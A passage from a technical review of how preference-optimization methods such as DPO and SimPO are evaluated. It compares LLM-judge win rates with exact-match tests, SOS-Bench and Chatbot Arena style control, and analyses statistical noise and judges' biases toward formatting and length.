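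The exact-match averages are noisy too. Liu and colleagues list about 500 questions for IFEval, 450 for GPQA and 760 for MUSR, so a score on any of them has a standard error of around two points. The standard error of the six-test average is roughly 0.6 points, and two methods need to differ by up to 1.7 points to be clearly different. On each Instruct model, all nine methods are within 1.6 points of each other. The tests therefore barely rank the methods on those models, and a low correlation with the judge would be likely even if the judge's ranking were correct. Noise is a weaker explanation for the Base models, where the averages spread over 3.4 and 6.4 points and the correlations are lowest.

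### The SimPO paper's own exact-match tests

Meng and colleagues also ran six exact-match tests, reported in an appendix: GSM8K, MMLU, TruthfulQA and three tests of science and common sense. The rank correlation between the LC win rate and the average score on these tests is 0.27 on Mistral-Base and 0.60 on Mistral-Instruct. It is −0.78 on Llama-3-Base and −0.88 on Llama-3-Instruct, so on both Llama models the ranking by test score is nearly the reverse of the judge's ranking.

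GSM8K alone causes the reversal. On Llama-3-Instruct, the SFT model scored 68.7. The score fell to 49.8 with DPO, 50.7 with SimPO and 43.9 with R-DPO, but stayed above 64 with CPO, SLiC-HF, RRHF and ORPO. Without GSM8K, the correlation on each Llama model becomes 0.55. Whether an exact-match average agrees with the judge can therefore depend on whether it includes one mathematics test.

The four methods that kept their GSM8K scores are the ones that also fine-tune on the preferred answer. On both Llama models, they rank in the top four on the appendix tests and in the bottom four by LC win rate. Meng and colleagues tested this by adding the same fine-tuning term to SimPO in the later Llama-3-Instruct runs. The GSM8K score rose from 55.7 to 64.1, and the LC win rate fell from 53.7% to 41.4%. This is better evidence than the rankings because only one part of the method changed.

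SimPO's results also depend on the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. Meng and colleagues varied it after users complained that the released Llama-3 models had become worse at other tasks. On GSM8K without worked examples in the prompt, the starting model scored 78.5. Training at a rate of 5e-7 gave an LC win rate of 44.6% and a GSM8K score of 77.0. Doubling the rate raised the LC win rate to 53.7% but lowered the GSM8K score to 57.4 and MMLU from 62.3 to 54.9. Choosing between the two models by LC win rate would therefore favor the one that had lost 21 points in mathematics.

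The loss may not extend to all mathematics. In the survey's results, Llama-3-Instruct lost less than two points on MATH, a harder test than GSM8K, after training with DPO, R-DPO or SimPO. Meng and colleagues suggest that the training data, the settings or a mismatch in the tests' prompt format could explain part of the drop on GSM8K. They also found that Google's Gemma-2-9B kept its GSM8K and MMLU scores after SimPO training.

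### Better conversation or better presentation

One defense of the judge is that the two tables measure different things. UltraFeedback mostly rewards helpful answers to open questions, and there is little reason to expect that learning to give clearer advice on a difficult conversation would improve a model's answers to science questions. If training made the models better to talk to without changing their knowledge, win rates would rise and most exact-match scores would stay the same. That is roughly what happened with the Instruct models, except on GSM8K. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, improved in nearly every run.

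The less favorable explanation is that the models learned a style the judge prefers. Examples in the SimPO paper give this some support. One AlpacaEval question asks what language people in Argentina speak. GPT-4 Turbo answered with a paragraph on Spanish and its local variety, while the SimPO-trained Llama-3-Instruct model also gave a numbered list on pronouns, slang and pronunciation. Meng and colleagues consider the second answer better formatted and easier to read, and therefore better. Both answers correctly name Spanish, so the preference is for presentation and extra detail. Some users would share that preference, though others would have been satisfied with a one-word answer.

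IFEval can help separate the two explanations because it checks by program whether an answer obeys explicit instructions, which is part of what people want from a chat model. On Llama-3-Base, SimPO raised the IFEval score from 29.0 to 40.8 and DPO raised it to 34.3, in line with the judge. On the Instruct models, SimPO's scores fell slightly, from 48.4 to 45.4 and from 50.7 to 48.8, while its LC win rates rose by 15.0 and 18.7 points. The falls are within sampling error, but a large improvement in following instructions should have raised the scores. Presentation probably explains more of the judged gain in the Instruct models, which their developers had already tuned for chat, than in the Base models.

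Human votes exist for one SimPO-trained model, a Gemma-2-9B chat model that was Meng and colleagues' best and that they submitted to Chatbot Arena. It ranked 25th, compared with 36th for the original, and was the highest-ranked model with fewer than 10 billion parameters on September 16, 2024. Its scores on mathematics and general knowledge differed from the original's by less than a point, so voters preferred something that the exact-match tests did not measure, as the judge's defenders would expect. But the judge may have exaggerated the improvement. The model's LC win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 72.4%, above the 55.0% of a newer GPT-4 Turbo, while voters ranked 24 models above it.

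The votes do not show whether SimPO is better than DPO, because voters compared the SimPO-trained Gemma with the original model. On the automatic benchmarks, a DPO-trained Gemma trailed the SimPO-trained one by 4.6 points in LC win rate and by only 0.2 on Arena-Hard. Voters may also be responding to presentation. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), which then ran the site, published a version of the ranking with style control, as in Arena-Hard. Arena reported that, with this adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially.

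## Twenty DPO variants trained under identical conditions

A survey that collects results from many papers can't isolate the effect of the loss, because the papers also differ in starting models, data, code and tuning. To isolate it, Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained DPO and 19 variants in the same way, changing only the loss, and found no variant that clearly beat the original.

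Li used the 1.5-billion-parameter chat model from Qwen 2.5, an open model family. The training pairs came from the model's own attempts at the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K. The score is the share of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems that the model answers correctly, with no judge involved. Li trained each variant five times, with different random seeds.

DPO averaged 49.8%. Eleven variants scored higher, led by ORPO with 53.9%, and eight scored lower. SimPO came last with 38.2%, 11.5 points below DPO, and this was the only difference that passed the significance test.

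### Why ORPO's lead did not pass the test

If ORPO and DPO were equally good, a gap of at least 4.1 points would still turn up in about 1.3% of such experiments. That is well below the usual 5% threshold, but Li made 19 comparisons. If they were independent and no variant differed from DPO, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% threshold would be 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%. The Bonferroni correction keeps that chance at or below 5% by dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons:

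$$\frac{0.05}{19} \approx 0.0026$$

ORPO's p-value of 0.013 is five times the corrected significance threshold. The result would also have failed the milder Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the share of false positives among the results declared significant.

Most of the uncertainty comes from DPO, whose scores had a standard deviation of 2.27 points, compared with 0.60 for ORPO. The standard error of the difference is

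$$\sqrt{\frac{0.60^2}{5}+\frac{2.27^2}{5}} \approx 1.05$$

ORPO's lead is nearly four times as large, but the test requires a larger one because five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. With these standard deviations, ORPO would have needed a lead of about 6.3 points to pass.

The finding that no variant beat DPO therefore makes very large gains unlikely, but it doesn't rule out gains of 3 or 4 points. A variant that really was 6 points better, with scores as scattered as DPO's, would pass the test only about half the time. Li writes that the design had an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point effect, which cannot be right if a 4.1-point lead failed the test. Li also puts the effect of the loss at about 1 point, yet 16 of the 19 variants differ from DPO by more than that.

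Other researchers have reported gains of that size with repeated training. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that its method beat DPO by 3.9 to 4.6 points, with three training seeds and a correction for multiple comparisons. Its scores varied by only 0.3 to 0.5 points between seeds. But the method learns from graded scores, while DPO learns only which of two answers is better, so the richer data may explain the gain. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for five seeds, but these change only how the finished model samples its answers, so they don't show how much the result would vary between training runs.

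Many of Li's runs that were meant to have different seeds were identical, because the code never passed a new seed to the component that shuffles the training data, so it used the same default each time. Li later found and fixed the bug and retrained five methods at 1.5B with three seeds each. Their order stayed the same, but ORPO was not among them.

In the 20-variant experiment, 12 variants had exactly the same final loss in all five runs, and Li doesn't explain why every variant's accuracy still varied. This variation matters for ORPO, which failed to pass the corrected threshold because DPO's scores were so widely spread. The three repaired DPO runs scored between 48.2% and 49.6%. ORPO's original runs would lead those by 4.8 points and pass the threshold. Comparing runs from before and after the repair isn't a proper test, but it makes ORPO's failure look fragile.

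If ORPO's lead over DPO is real, much of it may come from the fine-tuning term in ORPO's loss rather than from its treatment of preferences. Li also fine-tuned the model on correct solutions, without any preference pairs, and it scored 54.4%, about the same as ORPO.

### Identical settings and SimPO's low score

SimPO's result has a different problem. Li set $\beta$ to 0.1 for both DPO and SimPO, but the values aren't comparable because only SimPO's loss divides by answer length. PyTorch's documentation gives a typical range of 2.0 to 2.5 for SimPO.

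SimPO's loss sets a target margin of $\gamma/\beta$ between the average per-token log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. Li used $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 5, which requires the preferred answer's tokens to be, on average, about $e^5 \approx 148$ times as probable as the rejected answer's. With the ratio of 0.5 that Meng and colleagues recommend, the factor is only 1.6. Hardly any pair could reach a factor of 148, so training would keep widening the gap on pairs that the model already ranked correctly, with no reference model to limit the change. Li writes that each variant ran with its published default settings, but these are not SimPO's.

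Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tuned eight methods separately, including on mathematics with larger Qwen 2.5 models. At 7B, the best $\beta$ was 0.1 for DPO and 20 for SimPO. If the same holds at 1.5B, Li's shared value was the best one for DPO but 200 times too small for SimPO. Even after tuning, SimPO scored 78.9% on GSM8K, against 83.0% for DPO. Poor settings therefore probably explain much, but perhaps not all, of SimPO's 11.5-point deficit at 1.5B.

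The same problem affects *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, which reports that its method, MMPO, is less sensitive to $\beta$ than DPO and SimPO. Its experiments used values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.5, all far below SimPO's usual range.

### The reversal at 7B and the format of answers

Li repeated the comparison with fewer methods at other model sizes, and SimPO came first at 7B. Li's main GSM8K results use strict matching, which accepts an answer only in a prescribed format. The other common scoring rule, flexible matching, extracts a number from whatever the model wrote. In the table, "fine-tuning" means training on correct solutions without preference pairs, and the 1.5B figures come from the repaired runs.

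| Method | 1.5B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 54.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| IPO | 52.2 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

Under flexible matching, SimPO falls from first to fourth at 7B. A model can score lower under flexible matching if it gives the right answer in the required format and then writes other numbers. In the original runs, SimPO scored below DPO under flexible matching at every size for which Li gives both scores, by 6.8 points at 1.5B, 2.4 at 3B and 4.0 at 7B. SimPO's rise to first place therefore seems to come more from formatting than from better mathematics. Li also attributes the reversal partly to format, but presents it as an effect of scale in the paper's summary.

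The lead under strict matching is also uncertain, since it is only 2.0 points over DPO and each score has a sampling error of about 1 point. Li ran SimPO and DPO with two seeds at 7B, but the two seeds gave identical results and Li did not repeat the runs after fixing the bug, so there is effectively one training run for each method.

At 7B, Li also switched to LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. This switch could itself have changed the ranking, so Li trained three methods with and without LoRA at 3B, and the scores differed by less than 2 points. That is some evidence that LoRA didn't affect the ranking, but Li did no 7B run without it, and the 3B scores were so low under strict matching that they are a poor test.

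Before training, the 3B model scored 10.7% when the software matched answers strictly and 62.9% when it matched them flexibly. Fine-tuning on correct solutions raised the strict score by 7 points, to 18.0%, but lowered the flexible score by 19 points, to 44.3%. Style can therefore confound exact-match tests too. At 1.5B, the two rules differed by at most 1.4 points for the five methods in the table, so format is unlikely to explain SimPO's low score there.

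Under both rules, fine-tuning fell from best of the five methods at 1.5B to worst at 7B, while DPO moved up. Two other studies fit the 7B result better. In *PORT*, Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024) trained the 11-billion-parameter Falcon2 on GSM8K and found that DPO did better than fine-tuning, KTO and ORPO. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues compared six losses on the same model and data. DPO reached 93.5% on GSM8K, while the others reached 87% to 88%. Scale is a plausible reason for DPO's better results, but these studies also used different models and training data from Li's.

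On tests other than GSM8K, the choice of method hardly mattered. At 1.5B parameters, the scores of five methods spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.54 points on the harder MATH test, which is within sampling error. Averages over three tests of common sense and science were similarly close. But Li trained the models on mathematics and did not test conversation or instruction following, which most preference data are meant to improve.

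### Tuned methods compared by reward models and judges

Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) compared DPO, SimPO and LN-DPO on helpfulness and safety in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*. Like Winata and colleagues, they object to comparing new methods with poorly tuned baselines, so they ran a grid search for all three methods. The search took about 86,000 GPU-hours, compared with about 235 for Li's whole project.

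They trained Phi-3 Medium, a Microsoft model, and had a separate reward model score its answers. At their best settings, the three methods scored within 0.05 points of one another, and DPO scored 1.6. In direct comparisons, SimPO's answer scored higher than DPO's 51.1% of the time and lower 47.5% of the time. SimPO's answers were also 23% shorter, so a preference for long answers cannot explain this small lead. SimPO's larger hyperparameter search might explain it, because the grid had 24 combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for SimPO and only five values of $\beta$ for DPO.

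LN-DPO's answers were 16% shorter than DPO's, but its average score was only 0.3% higher. Liu and colleagues say in their survey that LN-DPO makes answers both less verbose and higher in quality, but this comparison supports the first claim much better than the second.

The methods differed more when their settings were good but not the best. For models at the 75th percentile of each search, DPO won 44.3% of comparisons with SimPO. Someone who can do only a few training runs may therefore do better with SimPO, even if the two methods are almost equal after a full search.

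Gorbatovski and colleagues reached a similar result with LLM judges. They trained Llama and Mistral models on UltraFeedback, trying at least six values of $\beta$ per method and usually several learning rates. On Llama 3.1 8B, the LC win rates of DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO were between 26.8% and 28.3%, with standard errors of around 0.8 points. SimPO led DPO by 0.8 points, compared with up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 in the SimPO paper.

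Even the order within this group depends on how one summarizes the search. ORPO had the highest LC win rate of the four from a single run (28.3%) but the lowest average over each method's three best settings (25.7%).

ORPO's good result also came from a modified version. Gorbatovski and colleagues moved its fine-tuning term into a separate first stage and added a $\beta$, which the original lacks. In an earlier experiment, the separate stage alone raised ORPO's LC win rate from 14.8% to 24.1%, slightly above DPO's 23.4%. In the SimPO paper, ORPO was well behind DPO on a similar Llama model. Two studies can therefore disagree about ORPO because they trained different versions of it.

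SimPO's changing position is easier to interpret with the results side by side:

| Study | Model | Measure | SimPO minus DPO (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | GSM8K, strict | −10.4 |
| Li | Qwen 2.5 7B | GSM8K, strict | +2.0 |
| Li | Qwen 2.5 7B | GSM8K, flexible | −4.0 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 7B | GSM8K | −4.0 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 14B | GSM8K | −1.5 |
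| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | AlpacaEval 2, LC | +0.8 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Arena-Hard | +2.5 |
| Ahrabian and colleagues | Phi-3 Medium | reward-model comparisons won | +3.6 |

SimPO scores slightly higher when a judge or reward model rates conversation, and lower on mathematics except under strict matching at 7B. The change of metric partly explains this, but the training data also changed, from chat preferences to mathematics problems. Tuning probably explains much of SimPO's large deficit at 1.5B. There is little sign that scale alone puts SimPO ahead, since the two 7B studies agree closely when flexible matching replaces strict matching.

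### A difference between losses that survived tuning

Gorbatovski and colleagues did find one property of the loss that mattered. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise, meaning that the loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, $r_w - r_l$. The other four methods they tested are pointwise. They raise the preferred answer's score and lower the rejected one's separately. ASFT, a pointwise relative of ORPO, has the loss

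$$-\log\sigma(r_w) - \log\sigma(-r_l)$$

Suppose the preferred answer scores 3 and the rejected one scores 1. The order is already right, and a pairwise loss depends only on the gap of 2. ASFT pushes the preferred score up with a weight of 1 − σ(3) = 0.05 and the rejected score down with a weight of σ(1) = 0.73, so it mostly lowers a score that is already the lower of the two. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that this uses up capacity the model could use for harder pairs.

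On Llama 3.1 8B, every pairwise method had a higher LC win rate than every pointwise one, and the group averages differed by 5.1 points. Eight methods can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, so if the grouping were irrelevant, the four pairwise methods would all rank highest with probability 1/70, or 0.014. On the 3B model, the group averages differed by only 0.5 points.

The groups might differ in other ways, so putting the same score into both kinds of loss is a better test. Gorbatovski and colleagues did this with the score from another variant, AlphaPO. At 14B, the pairwise version averaged 31.6% on six mathematics tests and the pointwise version averaged 29.2%. At 7B they were almost equal. This is fairly good evidence, without relying on a judge, that the form of the loss can matter, at least for some model sizes.

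### Preference data and the choice of algorithm

The choice of training data can matter more than the choice between these losses. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the 13B Tülu 2 model with DPO on 14 preference datasets and tested it on 11 benchmarks. The average score ranged from 51.5 with votes from Chatbot Arena to 61.0 with UltraFeedback, compared with 56.8 for the SFT model. Much of the drop with the Arena votes came from safety, which fell from 91.8 to 58.1. Without the two Arena datasets, the averages still ranged from 56.2 to 61.0.

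More data did not reliably help. HelpSteer, with about 9,000 pairs, gave an average of 58.0, and HH-RLHF, with about 159,000, gave 58.1.

Ivison and colleagues then compared DPO with PPO on five of the datasets. PPO's average was 0.7 points higher. Switching to PPO is a bigger change than replacing one DPO loss with another, yet it made less difference than the choice of dataset. PPO scored 3.4 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.9 points higher on coding, but 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. Someone who looked only at the judge's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 would have overestimated PPO's overall advantage and missed the loss of truthfulness.

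## SOS-Bench: judge preference against safety, knowledge and instruction following

When Ivison and colleagues replaced DPO with PPO, the judge's win rate rose while truthfulness fell. Feuer and colleagues (ICLR 2025) asked more generally whether LLM judges' preferences track progress in safety, knowledge and instruction following. They state in the abstract that the two do not correlate, but their data support the narrower claim that preference optimization can raise a judge's score a great deal while the other measures barely improve or get worse.

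### The definition of alignment and the tests

Feuer and colleagues start from the common description of a good assistant as helpful, honest and harmless. They measure helpfulness by instruction following, honesty by world knowledge and harmlessness by safety tests. They count one model as better aligned than another only if it scores significantly higher on all three, so a model that gains safety but loses knowledge is neither better nor worse aligned. They concede that honesty involves more than knowledge, but point out that a model needs knowledge to answer truthfully.

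Their benchmark, SOS-Bench ("Substance Outweighs Style"), combines 19 existing benchmarks with known answers:

| Part | Questions | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 22,550 | MMLU-Pro (12,000), BBH (6,750), GPQA, MATH, MuSR and five parts of LiveBench, a regularly updated test collection |
| Instruction following | 740 | IFEval (540) and one part of LiveBench (200) |
| Safety | 129,090 | BBQ (58,500), SaladBench (30,400), JailbreakHub (15,100) and nine others |

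The averages are weighted by test size, so a few large tests dominate. BBQ, a test for social stereotypes in a model's answers, supplies 45% of the safety questions. The "world knowledge" category also includes a good deal of mathematics, coding and reasoning. Instruction following is closest to the aim of preference training, but it has the fewest questions, and its scores have a margin of error of about 3.6 points, compared with 0.5 for knowledge and 0.3 for safety.

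### How judge scores compare with the three measures

The paper does not give correlations between judge scores and the three parts of SOS-Bench. The nearest figures are for eight leading chat models, whose Arena-Hard scores had a correlation of 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, Stanford's collection of standard tests, but 0.81 with Chatbot Arena. With only eight models, the 95% confidence interval for 0.51 runs from about −0.3 to 0.9. Chatbot Arena's human votes also had correlations of only 0.65 and 0.68 with LiveBench and HELM, so part of the gap between Arena-Hard and these tests reflects what people vote for.

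The before-and-after results are more informative. Feuer and colleagues compared versions of Llama-3-8B fine-tuned on three datasets, before and after DPO on UltraFeedback:

| Fine-tuning data | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
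| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

DPO raised the Arena-Hard score and lowered the knowledge score of all three models. None of them became better aligned, as Feuer and colleagues define alignment. The changes in instruction following were all within the margin of error, and only the Magpie model became much safer.

The judge's scores conflict more sharply with the three measures when only the SFT models are compared, before DPO. The Tülu 2 model beat the Magpie model on all three by more than the margin of error, so it was better aligned by the paper's definition, but the judge gave it 4.3 and the Magpie model 18.0.

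However, the judge's scores sometimes agree with the tests. The Magpie model had the largest gain on Arena-Hard and also the largest gains in safety and instruction following. Three models are too few to establish whether the scores and the tests generally agree.

Feuer and colleagues also trained the UltraChat model with five methods. IPO had the highest Arena-Hard score, 15.7, but the lowest scores for knowledge and instruction following. ORPO had the highest scores on both but came fourth on Arena-Hard, with 11.5. The rank correlation between Arena-Hard and each of these two measures is −0.90. With only five methods, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would arise by chance about one time in twelve, so it is only suggestive. But it fits the SimPO paper's results for Llama-3, where models trained with methods that also fine-tune on the preferred answer, such as ORPO,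 kept more of their mathematical ability and ranked lower with the judge.

The results for safety are less clear because the paper gives two safety scores for the UltraChat model after DPO, 48.5 and 46.8. Depending on which is correct, DPO made the model either slightly safer or less safe. The paper also gives two Arena-Hard scores for this model before DPO, 9.2 and 4.4, but DPO raised the score whichever is correct.

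### Why the supervised stage seemed to matter more

Feuer and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning affects alignment more than preference optimization does. Larger fine-tuning datasets were associated with higher scores on all three parts of SOS-Bench, and Arena-Hard was the only benchmark that did not follow this trend. The table above gives their conclusion some support, since the three SFT models differ by up to 7.2 points in instruction following and 6.7 in safety, while DPO changed these scores by at most 2.0 and 5.0.

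But the comparison is uneven, because DPO added about 60,000 examples to models already trained on 200,000 to 450,000. Feuer and colleagues expect that a larger preference dataset could change the result. Size does not explain everything, however, since Magpie, the largest of the three fine-tuning datasets, produced the lowest scores for instruction following and safety.

Feuer and colleagues also credit the variety of prompts, because models trained on specialist data did worse than general-purpose ones even in their own fields. The two best general-purpose datasets were also the largest, so this is weak evidence that variety itself helps. When they repeated the fine-tuning experiments with Mistral-7B, the trends were the same but the correlations were weaker.

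### Criteria behind the verdicts

To find out what judges reward, Feuer and colleagues rewrote Arena-Hard's instructions. The judge first compared the two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. The instructions told it not to favor longer answers and not to mix the criteria. Averaged over four judges (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), the correlations with the overall score were:

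| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

Feuer and colleagues take this as evidence that judges implicitly reweight the criteria, giving the most weight to style and completeness. However, these figures are correlations, which don't show how much weight a judge gives each criterion. If a judge gives the same answers high grades for both style and correctness, both grades will correlate with the verdict, even if only one of them affects it. In the paper's own factor analysis of 12,000 GPT-4o judgments, style, correctness and completeness all depend about equally on a single underlying factor, which suggests that this happens.

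That pattern resembles a halo effect, in which a general impression influences the grade for every criterion. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses judges that assess one criterion at a time in its main runs, partly to avoid this.

The judge's instructions also defined "style" unusually, as varied vocabulary and a friendly tone, without long lists, generic introductions or pat summaries. A high style grade is therefore poor evidence that the judge prefers lists and headings, unless it ignored its instructions. The low figure for conciseness is easier to interpret. The judge was told to value conciseness, but its conciseness grades had almost no relation to the overall score.

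A follow-up study looked at individual verdicts instead of the models' average scores. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, predicted each overall verdict $o_i$ from the five grades $f_{ij}$:

$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5} \beta_j f_{ij} + \epsilon_i$$

The error term $\epsilon_i$ is whatever the grades do not explain. Even with squares and products of the grades added to the equation, the unexplained share of the variance was 26% for GPT-4o mini, 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 71% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with reasoning. Converting the verdicts into Arena-Hard's ratings removed almost all of it. Models' average scores can therefore correlate almost perfectly even when individual verdicts follow the stated criteria only loosely. Grading the criteria separately changed the scores but not the order of the models, so a halo effect from grading them together is unlikely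 to be the whole explanation.

In another test, Feuer and colleagues introduced faults into the Magpie model's answers after DPO and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. Making the wording repetitive lowered the Arena-Hard score by 8%, changing one important fact in each answer lowered it by 13%, compressing the answers lowered it by 63%, and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96%.

This is better evidence of cause than the correlations, because only the answers changed. But the faults differed in size. Sarcasm affected nearly every sentence, while a factual error could occupy one line. In one example, a long plan for a chatbot advised the user to make sure some data was "not normalized", which a hurried reader could easily miss. The compressed answers also lost explanations that some users would want.

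People can make similar choices. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji studied crowd workers, experts and LLM judges, and found that answers with factual errors sometimes received better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

Judges do not reward every sign of quality, though. When Feuer and colleagues added references to make a model's answers look more authoritative, the score fell by almost half, and GPT-4o mini often called the references unnecessary.

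### Formatting after length control

The LC win rate adjusts only for length, so a model can still gain from other features that the judge likes. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested some of these features directly. They took answers with a particular feature, removed it, and asked GPT-4 Turbo to compare the two versions, using 200 pairs for each feature:

| Feature | Version with it wins | Tie | Version without it wins |
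|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| Exclamation marks | 62.5% | 36% | 1.5% |
| Lists | 44.5% | 53% | 2.5% |

When GPT-4 judged AlpacaEval answers from 258 models, the answers it preferred also contained formatting more often. Bold text appeared in 43% of the preferred answers and 17% of the rejected ones, and lists in 62% and 50%. The differences were smaller in about 50,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, at 7.6% against 4.5% for bold text and 39% against 32% for lists. The gap for exclamation marks was larger among people, at 2.7 percentage points compared with 1.5. The preferred answers were also longer, so these shares don't separate the effect of formatting from those of length and quality. The test with matched answers is therefore stronger evidence.

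Zhang and colleagues also used a reward model to rank eight models from the AlpacaEval leaderboard, before and after training the reward model to disregard bold text and lists. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from third place to first. Llama-3-70B fell from second to fifth, and a Llama-3-8B model trained with WPO, a DPO variant, fell from fourth to sixth. This suggests that formatting helped some high-ranking models, but a reward model built on Llama may not rank them the way AlpacaEval's judge would.

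Preference training can increase formatting too. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on data that included a few pairs favoring bold text and lists, then used it in three rounds of DPO on a Llama-3-8B SFT model. The share of answers with bold text rose from 0.4% to 27%, and the share with lists from 27% to 56%. The LC win rate rose from 10.2% to 33.1%. The model's GSM8K score also improved, from 76.9 to 80.5, so it learned more than formatting, but the LC win rate doesn't show how much of its increase came from formatting.

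Zheng, Pang and colleagues found in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) that giving the same irrelevant answer to every question could achieve a length-controlled (LC) win rate of 86.5%.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes Chatbot Arena's style control as a logistic regression on people's votes. The probability that model A's answer beats model B's is

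$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_{k=1}^{4}\gamma_k z_k\Big), \qquad z_k = \text{norm}\left(\frac{s_k(A)-s_k(B)}{s_k(A)+s_k(B)}\right)$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the models' ratings after the adjustment. The features $s_k$ are the answer's length in tokens and its counts of headings, bold passages and lists, and each $\gamma_k$ is the effect of one feature. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative, so a gap of 20 tokens gives a ratio of 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520. The normalization then puts the features on a common scale.

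Length had a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If two models have equal ratings and their answers differ in only one feature, one normalized unit of extra length gives a 56% chance of winning, and one unit of extra lists gives 51%. In people's votes, then, length mattered far more than formatting. The corrections still changed the ranking considerably:

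| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 16 | 14 | 8 | 11 |

Claude 3 Opus rose two places when the regression controlled only for length and eight when it controlled only for formatting. Small adjustments can change a model's rank a lot because many models had similar scores, and five shared sixth place before the correction. The formatting column also includes some of the effect of length, since heavily formatted answers tend to be long. The coefficient for lists rises from 0.031 to 0.111 when length is left out of the regression.

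Like AlpacaEval's length correction, this regression may attribute some effects of quality to style, as LMSYS acknowledges. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* introduces a later version that adds controls for the number of emojis and how positive or negative the answer sounds. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) reports that Arena-Hard's official configuration now includes style control.

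### What people value and how newer judges behave

Defenders of judge scores can reply that people also value clear presentation. A numbered list can make instructions easier to follow, so a judge that rewards one may reflect what users want. They can also argue, as with SimPO's win rates, that knowledge tests were never meant to measure chat quality.

This reply works better for the knowledge scores than for the planted errors, since users of a chat model presumably want correct answers. It also depends on judges liking formatting about as much as people do. *Judging the Judges* measured how much five models from 2024 and 2025 favored formatting, using pairs of answers with the same content, one formatted and one in plain prose. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the formatted answer minus the share in which it chose the plain one. It was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro,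 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B, but only 0.10 for GPT-4o.

On 30 of these pairs, two human raters chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four judges between 73% and 97%. The human sample is too small to tell whether people slightly prefer formatted answers or have no preference, but the most biased judges clearly chose them more often than these raters did. Outside chat benchmarks, *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) found that LLM judges of scientific ideas are also sensitive to presentation when the substance stays the same.

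Telling a judge to put accuracy first may not change a benchmark's result much. Yorke gave GPT-4.1 this instruction when it compared GPT-4.1 mini with o3-mini on 500 coding and mathematics prompts from Arena-Hard. The outcome changed on 26.9% of prompts, compared with 21.2% when Yorke reran the original instructions, but the average score moved by only 0.5 points out of 100. GPT-4.1 may already have prioritized accuracy on these technical prompts. Yorke did not check the verdicts against known answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the new instructions made the judge more accurate.

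## Changing the judge: length bias in 2026 models and the stability of rankings

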